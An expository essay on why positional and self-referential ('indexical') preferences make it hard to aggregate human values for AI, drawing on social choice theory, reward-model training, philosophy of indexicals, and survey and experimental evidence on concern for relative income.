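# Positional and indexical preferences as an obstacle to aggregating human values for AI

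## What positional and indexical preferences are

Suppose that Ana and Ben each want to be healthy and to finish first in the same race. Both wants refer to the person who has them, because Ana wants health and victory for Ana, and Ben wants them for Ben. They can both be healthy, but they can't both finish first. The same difficulty can arise when someone tries to combine many people's wishes into one decision. Economists and voting theorists have long studied that task, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, because they train their systems on many people's judgements.

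An *indexical* preference is one whose content depends on who holds it. Ana and Ben could both write down "that I be healthy", and the same sentence would ask for two different things. A *positional* preference is about how much a person has, or how others regard that person, compared with other people. The wish to finish first has both properties. Other wishes have only one of them, or neither:

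| | Positional | Not positional |
|---|---|---|
| **Indexical** | "That I finish first" | "That I be healthy" |
| **Not indexical** | "That nobody earn more than ten times what anyone else earns" | "That the Amazon rainforest survive" |

People who share a wish about the rainforest or the spread of incomes want the same world, so their wishes don't conflict with each other, though they may well conflict with those of people who want something else. Wishes for one's own health can conflict when two patients need medicine and there is only one dose, but a second dose resolves the conflict. If two runners each want to finish ahead of the other, no increase in supply can satisfy both. Some positional wishes are milder. Everyone can have "no less than my neighbours", provided that everyone has the same amount.

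People also hold such preferences on behalf of a group. A *group-victory preference* is a preference that one's own group beat or outrank another, apart from what the group gains in absolute terms. Someone who holds it strongly might choose a settlement that gives "us" 5 and "them" 3 over one that gives "us" 6 and "them" 8. The preference is indexical because it refers to "us", and positional because it compares the two groups. Members of one group can all share it, but it still sets them against everyone in the other.

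### Four tools

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number to represent how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Ana's might give 10 to being healthy and winning, 7 to being healthy and coming second, and 0 to being ill.

An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no change would make anyone better off by their own standards without making someone else worse off. If both runners twist an ankle in a pothole that the organisers could easily have filled, the outcome is not Pareto-efficient. If both runners stay healthy, "Ana first" and "Ben first" are both Pareto-efficient, so the standard doesn't help choose between them. A conflict is *zero-sum* when every gain to one party is an equal loss to the others. If first place is worth 1 point and second place is worth 0, a race between two people who care only about placing is zero-sum because the total is 1 whoever wins.

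An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking of outcomes or one choice. Majority voting is a familiar example, but there are many others, and they can give different results from the same preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A.

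- The Borda count gives an option two points for each voter who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs starts from the head-to-head majorities, which here run in a circle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Dropping the narrowest result, A over B, leaves B on top.

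So the same 23 people "collectively prefer" any of the three, depending on the rule.

### How feedback training combines ratings

Developers of language models apply an aggregation rule whether or not they mean to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping a model's behaviour after its initial training, people known as annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a single number, so that differences between the numbers match the annotators' choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

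P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of zero between two responses' scores predicts an even split among annotators, and a gap of 2 predicts that about 88 per cent will choose the higher-scoring response. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

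*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what this procedure does when annotators disagree. The procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Where people want different things, fitting r amounts to holding a vote by Borda count. This result holds exactly in an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response whatever score fits best. At the best fit, the rate at which the formula predicts a response will beat a randomly drawn rival equals the actual rate. The predicted rate rises with r, so ranking responses by r ranks them by how often they beat a random rival, which is their Borda score.

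When 23 annotators with the rankings above compare three responses, C beats a randomly chosen rival 54 per cent of the time, B 52 per cent and A 43 per cent. Training would favour C, although 13 of the 23 annotators prefer B to C. Before training, many developers replace each split verdict with the majority's label. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by majority vote. In this example each response beats one rival, so all three tie.

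Actual reward models differ from the ideal case because they score all responses with one shared set of parameters, so raising one score shifts others. The survey reports a theorem that a simple linear reward model can then rank one response below another even though every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one, which is a failure of Pareto efficiency.

The reward r cannot capture indexical preferences because it depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who is judging. Suppose the prompt asks for a report on last night's match, and half the annotators support each team. Each annotator wants the report that flatters "my team", so the comparisons split evenly and the fitted gap is zero, as it would be if none of them cared. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong,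 opposite preferences. Two comparisons from each annotator are enough to tell these populations apart under mild conditions.

Most of what annotators rate, such as code or summaries, has little bearing on who ranks above whom. The problem grows with the power of the system. Some proposals would have a very capable AI serve everyone's combined values. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of 2004, under which an AI would act on what humanity's wishes would agree on if people knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI would have to handle the conflict between many people who each want to come first.

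In 2010 the writer Phil Goetz illustrated the difficulty with two imaginary AIs, each built to give people what they value. The first serves people with non-positional wants, who value a car, for example, for its own properties. Its task is hard because it has to work out what everybody wants and then supply it. The second serves people who value a car by how it ranks among all cars, and who want above all to be thought better than others. Its task is impossible because giving everybody a Rolls-Royce would leave the order of status unchanged, and raising one person's standing lowers that of others by about as much. Goetz speculated about workarounds, such as drugs that heighten the feeling of high status and dull the pain of low status, and he rejected the idea that the AI should correct such wants.

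"Impossible" describes the case where people want nothing except rank, and Goetz granted that no real person is like that. An AI serving Ana and Ben could give both their health while disappointing one of them about the race. The difficulty that remains depends on how much of what people want is rank itself.

### Rank for its own sake and rank as a means

One reply to Goetz is that people who chase status really want the things it brings, and this is surely true of some of them. *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* (Postlewaite, 1997) describes a model in which people care only about what they and their children consume. Couples share their wealth, and the richest women marry the richest men. This gives everyone a reason to save more than their rivals, so they appear to care about their wealth rank even though it has no place in their underlying preferences. The apparent concern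 with rank depends on the marriage custom, and people save less in a version where men inherit their rank regardless of wealth. Houses in scarce locations and places at elite schools go to the highest bidders, which gives people a similar reason to want to be richer than others. Among apes, high rank brings food and mates, and a strong male can offer better protection.

The same facts about apes support the opposite view. If high rank helped our ancestors survive and reproduce over a long enough period, a taste for rank may have become innate, as the taste for sweet food did, and it would outlast the conditions that made it useful. Postlewaite finds this argument compelling for some general concern with rank, but doubts that evolution could have fixed the details, such as a desire for the most advanced university degree. He also raises an intermediate possibility, that parents instil a desire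 for rank in their children because it will benefit them, and that to the child it feels no different from an innate one. For anyone trying to satisfy people's wants as they are, the origin of this desire matters less than whether it would go away if people got the partner, the safety or the house some other way.

Some experimenters have tried to remove the other routes. In *Status as a Valued Resource*, a 1999 working paper, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler had 80 students play a two-stage game in groups of four. Each player had 30 cards and sent in as many as they liked. The experimenter mixed the group's cards and drew one, and its owner won the first stage. The experimenter then added blanks to the winner's leftover cards to make 30 and drew again for $20. Each card the winner had sent in therefore lowered their chance of getting the money.

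Thirty-six of the students played a version in which the experimenters announced the first-stage winner and encouraged the others to offer congratulations. They spent 17.72 cards on average, against 16.09 among the 44 who played without the announcement. The players parted afterwards, so they could not have benefited from a reputation. This is decent evidence that people will pay for recognition itself, but the effect was small and came entirely from the men. Players who cared only about the money would each have spent about 13 cards in equilibrium, so even the group without the announcement overspent, and the experiment does not isolate why.

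Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, sold people a good with no use except comparison. Participants earned money at a task and could spend it on digital decals that their peers saw and that paid nothing. They bought the decals, and their spending rose roughly one-for-one with the average spending of their peers. They spent more when their peers could see who had bought what, but they also spent when their peers were anonymous and there was no audience to impress.

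The experiment also suggests that "position" is more about the gaps between people than about rank. Someone who wants a particular rank should spend just a little more than the peer below, but participants rarely did. In the best-fitting model, people compare themselves with each peer in turn, dislike being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, and become less sensitive as the gap widens. An AI would have more room to reconcile these people's preferences than those of the people Goetz imagined, because it could narrow the gaps between them without having to decide who gets which rank.

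If people want rank both for itself and for what it brings, growing wealth should affect the two desires differently. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours' situation, from needs we feel only because meeting them lifts us above our fellows. He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher a century later, and thought absolute needs might soon be satisfied. Needs of the second kind "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general level. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that not everyone can be first in a contest, even in a world where technology can supply almost anything instantly.

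Abundance may resolve the instrumental concern for some goods, but housing in desirable places is a harder case. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one good that automation makes ever cheaper and another, such as land, in fixed supply. The total rent on the fixed good is proportional to M − qX, where M is the economy's general resources and qX is what people spend on the automated good, so rent rises when that spending falls. This happens if people soon have enough of the automated good and use the money they save to bid for land. If lower prices instead lead them to buy so much more that their total spending on it rises, land becomes cheaper. The model is theoretical, uses simulated numbers and one convenient form for people's tastes, and doesn't forecast which case will hold.

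Song also shows that once spending on the automated good has settled, each person's share of the land is a weighted average of their share of everyone's purchasing power and their share of existing ownership. Because the formula depends only on shares, doubling everyone's purchasing power brings nobody closer to getting a house by the sea. A person who wants such a house therefore has a reason to want to be richer than other people, even if they have no interest in status.

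## How people can want the same thing and still conflict

In the sixteenth century, Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V fought repeatedly over the Duchy of Milan. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), repeats a pledge that Francis supposedly made, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also", meaning that he too wanted Milan. The origin of the story is unclear. An inquiry headed *Quote*, on a linguists' mailing list, cites an 1853 magazine in which Charles says of Francis, "he wants it for himself and so do I".

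Kant was answering philosophers who thought that the pursuit of happiness could be a universal moral law because everyone desires happiness. He replied that a law everyone follows ought to bring people into harmony, but this one would do the opposite, because each person has a separate object, their own welfare. One person's welfare may happen to fit with another's, but the shared wish doesn't ensure it. Kant added that even if people agreed completely about what is pleasant and how to get it, self-love still wouldn't be a law. In the case of Milan, such agreement made the conflict between Francis and his rival worse, because both rulers wanted the same city.

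Kant concluded that a law bringing all such inclinations into harmony is "quite impossible" to find. Such a law would have to hold in every case. Someone choosing one outcome for a group needs much less, and the Milan story doesn't show that they will fail.

### The word "I"

Two philosophical papers from 1979 help to explain how the joke works. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He then stopped and straightened the sack. He did this because he believed "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had seen himself in a mirror and taken the reflection for somebody else, he could have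 believed that the man he saw was making a mess, and he would have pushed his cart faster to catch him.

Perry concluded that we should distinguish a believer's state from what they believe. All the shoppers who think "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and each will look in their own cart. But what they believe differs, because each belief is about a different shopper. The same distinction applies to wants. Francis and Charles were in the same state, which led each to send an army to Milan, but they wanted different things, since Francis wanted Francis to have Milan and Charles wanted Charles to have it.

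Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, described such cases differently, treating the object of a want as a property that the person wants to have, such as being healthy or living in a better part of town. (*De se* is Latin for "about oneself".) This covers wishes about the world too, because someone who wants the Amazon rainforest to survive wants the property of living in a world where it does. Francis and Charles wanted the same thing on Lewis's account, namely the property of possessing Milan, but not on Perry's. Both accounts give the same answer about which ruler any given treaty would please.

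Lewis also argued that some wants about oneself can't be reduced to wants about the world. In his example, two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Neither would exchange this world for any other. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new want, but he still wouldn't want any fact about the world to be different. A ranking of whole worlds from best to worst can't represent this extra want.

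Some philosophers doubt that indexicals have any special importance. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever wrote in 2013 that "the entire topic is an illusion". *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* rejects that verdict, and Perry (2022) still maintained in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that some indexicals are essential. Their dispute is about how to explain thought and action. It doesn't affect the conflict over Milan, because Francis and Charles can't both be its sole ruler under any theory of belief.

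For the purpose of combining preferences, a small formula captures what Perry and Lewis have in common. Let w(x, i) be how well outcome x fulfils a certain want when person i is the one who has it. For the want "that I hold Milan", w is 1 if person i holds Milan in outcome x and 0 otherwise. Everyone who has the want shares this one function w. Putting a particular person in the place of i gives that person's own utility function, u_i(x) = w(x, i):

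| Outcome | Charles's utility | Francis's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Charles holds Milan | 1 | 0 |
| Francis holds Milan | 0 | 1 |
| The Sforza family holds Milan | 0 | 0 |

The same rule for forming wants has produced two utility functions that rank different outcomes highest, and it would produce a third for anyone else who wanted the duchy.

### Putting names in place of "I"

Anyone who wants to combine preferences must first replace "I" with the speaker's name. Aggregation rules compare how different people rank the same outcomes, and "I hold Milan" isn't an outcome until we know who is speaking. John Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities, for instance, assumes that everyone has preferences over the same set of prospects. If a pollster asked Charles and Francis whether they agreed with the statement "I should rule Milan", both would say yes, and the pollster might report a consensus.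 With names in place of "I", the poll would show one vote for Charles and one for Francis. It would also reveal a small amount of common ground. If each man cares only about ruling Milan himself, leaving it to the Sforzas is not Pareto-efficient between them, because giving it to either rival would please him without making the other worse off.

Replacing "I" with a name also loses information. Suppose Francis has a loyal minister who wants him to have Milan. The minister and the king would have the same utilities, although the king wants Milan for himself and the minister wants it for someone else. If a son succeeds Francis and inherits his ambition, the son will want Milan for himself. One could predict this from the form "that I hold Milan", but not from the entry "Francis holds Milan". A rule that treats people's wishes for themselves differently from their wishes about others needs the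 form too. It is better to record both the shared form and the person "I" refers to, without mistaking the shared form for agreement about what should happen.

The substitution has to pick out the right person, which is harder for a machine than it sounds. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, points out in *Where do selfish values come from?* that people's selfishness can't depend on a detailed description of themselves in their brains, since nobody is born with one. A commenter suggested that the brain needs only a pointer, like a stored number that marks a place in a computer's files. The same number copied to another computer leads to different data.

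*De Dicto and De Se Reference Matters for Alignment* applies this point to AI. The "me" in a person's thoughts refers to whoever controls the thinker's body, so a system that copied Ana's wish "that I be healthy" word for word would have a wish about itself. A reply to a companion post, *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, was that inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from what they do, avoids the problem. Such a system watches a particular human and can attach the want to that human. The reply seems right for a system that keeps a separate record for each person. It does not solve the problem for the reward models of the previous section, whose developers pool the judgements of many annotators and leave out who made them.

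### Can anyone want everybody to win?

Moral philosophers encountered the same structure in debating egoism, the doctrine that each of us ought to look after our own interests and care about other people's only so far as they serve our own. Brian Medlin argued in 1957 that nobody can consistently hold this doctrine as an ultimate principle that applies to everyone. He set aside the person who says only "I shall look after myself", because that is not a principle for anyone else. He also set aside the person who recommends selfishness because it will make everybody better off, since that person is actually a utilitarian.

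Medlin thought that people who assert an ultimate principle express their own wants and try to produce similar wants in their hearers. *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (Hauptli, 2013) applies this to an egoist called Brian and three others, Tom, Dick and Harry. Brian expresses the wish that he himself come out on top and indifference to the other three. He also expresses the wish that Tom come out on top and indifference to everyone else, including himself, and he does the same for Dick and Harry. Only one of them can come out on top, and Brian both cares and doesn't care about each. Medlin objected that such a set of wants can't guide anyone's actions. He did not call it a logical contradiction, and he accepted that people often have inconsistent attitudes.

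John Hospers answered in 1961, in a passage that Hauptli quotes, that Brian could express the weaker hope that each of them *tries* to come out on top, much as an impartial spectator hopes for a hard-fought game. This hope is consistent, but Hospers's egoist has to enjoy the contest for its own sake. An egoist who only wants to win would prefer that the others didn't try.

Jesse Kalin's "In Defense of Egoism" (1970) addresses this harder case with the example of a chess player who sees that her opponent ought to move his bishop and put her king in check. She doesn't want him to make the move and has no duty to point it out, so she sits quietly and hopes he misses it. By "ought" she means that he has good reason to make the move, given that he is trying to win. She can recognize that reason without adopting his aim.

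Medlin's argument works only if "you ought to" implies "I want you to". Games show that it doesn't, so Kalin has the stronger argument. Medlin's case still supports a narrower point about publicity, which is that an egoist usually has good reason not to teach egoism to rivals. Showing that egoism is consistent also doesn't settle whether it is reasonable. *Egoism and the Structure of Practical Reasoning* (1985), a doctoral dissertation, grants that Kalin's defence of egoism is the best to date but objects that egoistic reasoning lacks the objectivity that an adequate basis for action requires.

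Kalin's reply works only for a competitor, who can acknowledge Tom's reasons without adopting his aim. An AI that sets out to fulfil everybody's wants adopts the aim that Tom come out on top, and the same aim for Dick, Harry and Brian. That is very nearly the set of aims Medlin described, so his argument fairly describes an aggregator's position even though it fails against egoists.

Medlin's complaint that a set of conflicting wants can't guide action is too strong even here. Someone who wants both to sleep late and to catch a train decides which matters more, and an aggregator can likewise weight conflicting wants. Weighting doesn't help when four people want first place equally badly. The aggregator could then draw lots or, like Hospers's spectator, make sure everyone has a fair chance, whoever wins. Either approach is defensible, but it can't give all four people what they want.

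### When everyone pursues their own aims

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the terms many philosophers now use for this difference. An *agent-neutral* aim, such as "that children be safe", is the same for everyone, while an *agent-relative* aim, such as "that my children be safe", differs from person to person. People who act on indexical wants have agent-relative aims, and the second example shows that these need not be selfish.

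Parfit's result is that people can all succeed in doing what is best for their own agent-relative aims and end up with every one of those aims worse achieved. Suppose that Ana and Ben each have to choose, with no chance to make a deal, between keeping 1 unit of some benefit and giving the other person 2 units. Each cell shows Ana's total and then Ben's:

| | Ben keeps | Ben gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
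| **Ana gives** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If each wants as much as possible for themselves, Ana does better by keeping, whatever Ben does. She gets 1 instead of 0 if he keeps, and 3 instead of 2 if he gives. The same is true for Ben, so both keep and end up with 1 each. If both had the agent-neutral aim of making the total as large as possible, both would give, because giving adds 2 to the total and keeping adds only 1. Each would then have 2, a better result for Ana even by her own selfish aim. The same reasoning applies if the units go to Ana's child and Ben's child, so two devoted parents who each put their own child first would leave both children with less.

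Parfit did not think this refuted the theory that it is rational for each person to pursue their own interests, because that theory is about one person at a time, and Ana and Ben each chose what was best for themselves given what the other was doing. But he thought it counted against a morality with agent-relative aims, because a morality is something for a group to follow together. An aggregator resembles a morality in that it chooses for Ana and Ben at once. It can move them from 1 each to 2 each, which both would prefer. Some conflicts between indexical wants are therefore easier for an aggregator to resolve than for the people who have them.

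This conflict can even arise between a person and their later self. In an example from the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*, someone is about to copy you. One of the two resulting people will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for themselves and 2 units for the other. If you think beforehand that you are equally likely to become either person, you should hope that the chooser is generous, because your expected pleasure is 1 unit with a generous chooser and half a unit with a selfish one. But a chooser who cares only about their own pleasure will take the single unit. Both people have your memories and your selfish disposition, and the only change is that "I" now refers to one of them. An egoist who foresaw this would want to become a different kind of agent before being copied.

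### Is "human values" an indexical phrase?

Jessica Taylor, who has worked as an AI alignment researcher, extends the point from individuals to the species in *Selfishness, preference falsification, and AI alignment* (2021). Taylor argues that "human values", the field's term for what an AI should serve, is "effectively indexical". If octopuses had become intelligent and invented computers first, their researchers would be talking about octopus values. Taylor adds that we understand the word "human" by reference to actual humans, and which humans we find depends on where and when we are.

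An indexical phrase changes its reference when the speaker changes. "My values" refers to Ana's values when Ana says it and to Ben's when Ben does. "Human values" isn't indexical in this way, because an octopus who said it would still be referring to ours. The octopus researchers would use a different phrase, but the thought leading them to it would be indexical, "let us build something that serves *our* values". Taylor's point about finding actual humans is better, and it resembles Hilary Putnam's observation that people fix the meaning of "water" by pointing at the stuff around them. But everyone now alive is pointing at the same species, so when Ana and Ben both ask for an AI that serves human values, they aren't in the position of Francis and Charles.

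The claim is more plausible for time. If "human values" implicitly means the values of people alive now, then someone using the phrase in 1700 was asking for something different from someone using it today, and the choice of date needs to be justified.

Taylor also argues that we should expect any accurate account of what humans value to include indexical wants. Nerves connect Alice's brain to her own digestive system and not to Bob's, so it would be silly for her brain to care about both equally. People who profess to want only the common good may be hiding indexical wants because others disapprove of them, and an average of what people profess could bear little resemblance to what anyone wanted. Taylor relies more on argument and personal experience than on data. If the argument is even partly right, an aggregator can't avoid the conflict by asking people only for their impartial wishes,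 because it would then serve wishes that some of them don't have.

### Wants that leave room for other people

An indexical want need not prevent anyone else from getting what they want. If Francis only wanted what Milan would bring him, he and Charles could have shared its revenues, or one of them could have taken another territory in exchange. They might have haggled for years over how to divide things, but a larger supply of duchies would have helped. *When Wanting the Best Is Bad* (Fredericks 2018) identifies a class of desires for which no supply is large enough. A desire is *exclusionary* if the way the person conceives of its object makes it logically impossible, once they have it, for anyone else to have it too. For example, only one person in a town can own a telescope better than all the others, even though everyone can own a good one.

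That impossibility comes from the positional element, the comparison with other people. Some comparisons don't produce it, since everyone can have "no less than my neighbours". But when each person wants to be ahead, they have no room to compromise. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between keeping and giving, and each cares only about how far ahead of the other they are. They get 1 each if both keep and 2 each if both give. They are level either way, so the gain that an aggregator could have offered them is worth nothing to either. If Ana gets 3 and Ben gets 0, she is 3 ahead and he is 3 behind. Doubling every amount would put her 6 ahead and him 6 behind.

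## How much people care about their rank

Ana and Ben were an extreme case because each cared only about being ahead of the other. Most people also want money for what it buys, and the less they care about rank, the more an aggregator can do to please them all. Economists measure concern for rank with the *degree of positionality*, the share of the value of an extra unit of income that comes from having more than others. The degree is 0 for someone who ignores other people's incomes and 1 for someone who gains nothing from a pay rise that everybody else gets too.

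### Choosing between imaginary societies

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked Americans whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About 48 per cent preferred the first option, according to *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001). Respondents cared most about their standing in physical attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their standing in holidays. Only 20 per cent preferred having one week off when others had none to having two weeks off when others had four.

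A single question of this kind sorts people into two groups but doesn't measure how much they care. In *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) therefore gave Swedish students a series of choices between two societies. The students picked the one where an imagined grandchild would be more content, a framing meant to take their minds off their own circumstances. In one pair, the grandchild would earn either $2,500 a month where the average was $3,000, or $2,300 where the average was $2,000.

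To turn such choices into a degree of positionality, suppose that a person values an income x, in a society where the average is x̄, at

v = (1 − δ)x + δ(x − x̄) = x − δx̄.

The weight δ on the person's lead over the average is the degree of positionality. When someone finds two societies equally good, their values of v are equal, and rearranging gives

δ = (own income given up) ÷ (fall in the average).

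A student who chooses $2,300 gives up $200 to lower the average by $1,000, so their δ must be at least 0.2. The researchers vary the grandchild's income from one question to the next and record where each student switches. In an alternative version, people care about the ratio of their income to the average, so v = x/x̄^γ, where γ is the degree. This version fitted the Swedish answers somewhat better. On average, the students cared strongly about relative income, and they also disliked inequality. Johansson-Stenman and colleagues calculated that, if people have such tastes, extra income for one person can lower the sum of everyone's welfare, even when that person is far from extremely rich.

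Alpizar and colleagues put similar questions to 325 students at the University of Costa Rica. The average degree was 0.40 on the first formula and 0.45 on the second, so a little under half the value of a small raise came from getting ahead of other people. But few students were close to the average. About 44 per cent had a degree below 0.1, and 31 per cent had a degree above 1 on the ratio formula.

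That top group's answers are hard to believe. Someone with a degree above 1 would rather their grandchild earned 200,000 colones a month where the average is 240,000 than 300,000 where the average is 360,000. The grandchild would earn a third less and still be below average by the same proportion. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some students followed a simple rule to save effort, or wanted to see themselves as people who do, or don't, care about status. They also discarded 13.5 per cent of the answers to the income questions as inconsistent.

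The same students made choices about goods that the grandchild's employer would provide. On the ratio formula, the median degree was between 0.5 and 0.75 for cars and housing, and below 0.25 for holidays and insurance. This order was expected, but about half the students chose the positional option for holidays, far more than in the American survey. One reason may be that the students learned from the questions what everyone else had. In ordinary life we can see a neighbour's car but not their insurance policy, so the method probably exaggerates how much people compare the less visible goods.

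Later surveys broadly confirm the pattern across goods. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, got mostly consistent results in France. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed 1,552 people in Germany and included a "no preference" option. The positional share was 32.8 per cent for income, 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for debt. A child's intelligence was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

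The table applies the first formula to five of these questions. Anyone who chooses the smaller amount has a degree above the figure in the fourth column.

| Question | Smaller amount | Larger amount | δ if indifferent | Chose smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US (Solnick and Hemenway) | $50,000; others $25,000 | $100,000; others $200,000 | 0.29 | 48% |
| Holidays, US (Solnick and Hemenway) | 1 week; others none | 2 weeks; others 4 | 0.25 | 20% |
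| Monthly income, Costa Rica (Alpizar and colleagues) | 288,000 colones; average 240,000 | 300,000 colones; average 360,000 | 0.10 | 56% |
| Monthly income, Costa Rica (Alpizar and colleagues) | 200,000 colones; average 240,000 | 300,000 colones; average 360,000 | 0.83 | 31% |
| Monthly income, Germany (Behringer and colleagues) | €3,000; others €2,000 | €4,000; others €6,000 | 0.25 | 33% |

To test whether people choose the smaller amount because they care about rank, Behringer and colleagues asked respondents how often they compared themselves with others. Those who did so more often were more likely to choose the positional option for every item except debt. For leisure, the link disappeared when the researchers controlled for other attitudes, such as a belief in hard work, which can make people want longer hours regardless of what others do. People dissatisfied with their income tended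 to avoid the positional answer on income, presumably because they needed the money, so the German figure may understate how much people care about rank.

The evidence on which people care most about rank is mixed. In Costa Rica, women gave more positional answers than men, and students of economics, law and social science gave more than students of technology and natural science. But Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of age, gender or income in a 2005 survey, as noted in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Health and safety were among the least positional items in that survey, so an aggregator could improve both for everyone without setting people against each other.

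### Being richer and looking richer

Someone who chooses to out-earn their neighbours might enjoy it privately or want the neighbours to know. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) separated these two motives in experiments with 4,934 Americans. The income version specified the participant's income, the country's average income, and what other people believed the participant earned. The researchers illustrate the trade-off with a choice between earning $100,000 while everyone knows it and earning $90,000 while everyone believes it is $120,000. The incomes in the experiment were lower.

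Bottan and colleagues worried that people would be too embarrassed to admit to vanity, so in their preferred version they asked participants to predict which option most others would choose, and paid a $2 bonus for accurate guesses. They assumed that participants would project their own tastes onto others. The answers implied that people would give up 0.164 per cent of their income to lower the average income by 1 per cent, and 0.259 per cent to look 1 per cent richer. The first figure is a degree of positionality of about 0.16 on the ratio formula, with other people's beliefs about one's income held fixed, which is well below the Costa Rican average of 0.45.

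In Bottan's study, the best estimate was that being richer than others didn't matter at all, and at most it mattered 19.3 per cent as much as looking richer. But participants in the experiment by Freer and colleagues spent real earnings on useless decals even when their peers were anonymous. A private taste for being ahead probably does exist, because Bottan's participants had only imaginary incomes at stake.

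When Bottan and colleagues asked a separate group directly about their own choices, the result for appearances reversed: people on average preferred to look poorer than they were. The researchers attributed this to a taboo on showing off. But they also cite evidence that most people think others care more about status than they do. If so, a bonus for predicting other people's choices would reward cynical answers, and the paid version may overstate concern about status by as much as the direct version understates it.

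The averages also combine opposite preferences. Bottan and colleagues estimate that 58.6 per cent of participants would rather have poorer peers and 41.4 per cent richer ones. These shares are rough because each person made at most five choices, but a preference for richer peers makes sense, since they can pay for better public services. In the versions about school grades and car safety, participants on average wanted their peers to do better, though they still wanted others to think highly of their own grades and cars. Everyone benefits from an educated society and safe drivers, and this benefit apparently outweighed any wish to be the cleverest or the safest.

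### Happiness and other people's incomes

Other researchers avoid imaginary choices by comparing how happy people say they are with what those around them earn. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) used a national survey that interviewed 8,944 Americans living in couples between 1987 and 1994 and asked them to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about as large a drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own earnings.

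*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016), however, distinguishes four ways that neighbours' earnings can affect people: rich neighbours help pay for public goods, they push up the cost of living, their success may be a sign of what one will earn oneself, and people may simply care about the comparison, whether from envy or from altruism. In American data, people's wellbeing was higher when others in their postal district earned more, but lower when incomes were higher across the wider metropolitan area. Envy alone could explain this pattern only if people envied those across town and not those next door. Claudia Senik's *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004) found that Russians were more satisfied when people similar to them earned more, apparently because they took it as good news about their own prospects. An aggregator could easily satisfy people who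 enjoy others' success for that reason, as long as their own earnings then rose as they expected.

Some studies come closer to isolating the effect of comparison because people learn what others earn while their own incomes stay much the same. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card and colleagues told a random selection of University of California employees about a website listing their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the median for similar staff became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those who earned more became no happier. Because the employees were selected at random, this is strong evidence that learning about colleagues' pay made the lower earners less satisfied. It is weaker evidence of envy, since they may also have seen the lower pay as a sign that their employer was treating them unfairly.

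In 2001, Norwegian tax records became easy to search online, so people could look up almost anyone's income. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the change widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29 per cent and the life satisfaction gap by 21 per cent. Fairness at work is a less likely explanation because the records covered the whole country. But the change let Norwegians see their own rank and let others see it too, so the study doesn't show which of these widened the gaps.

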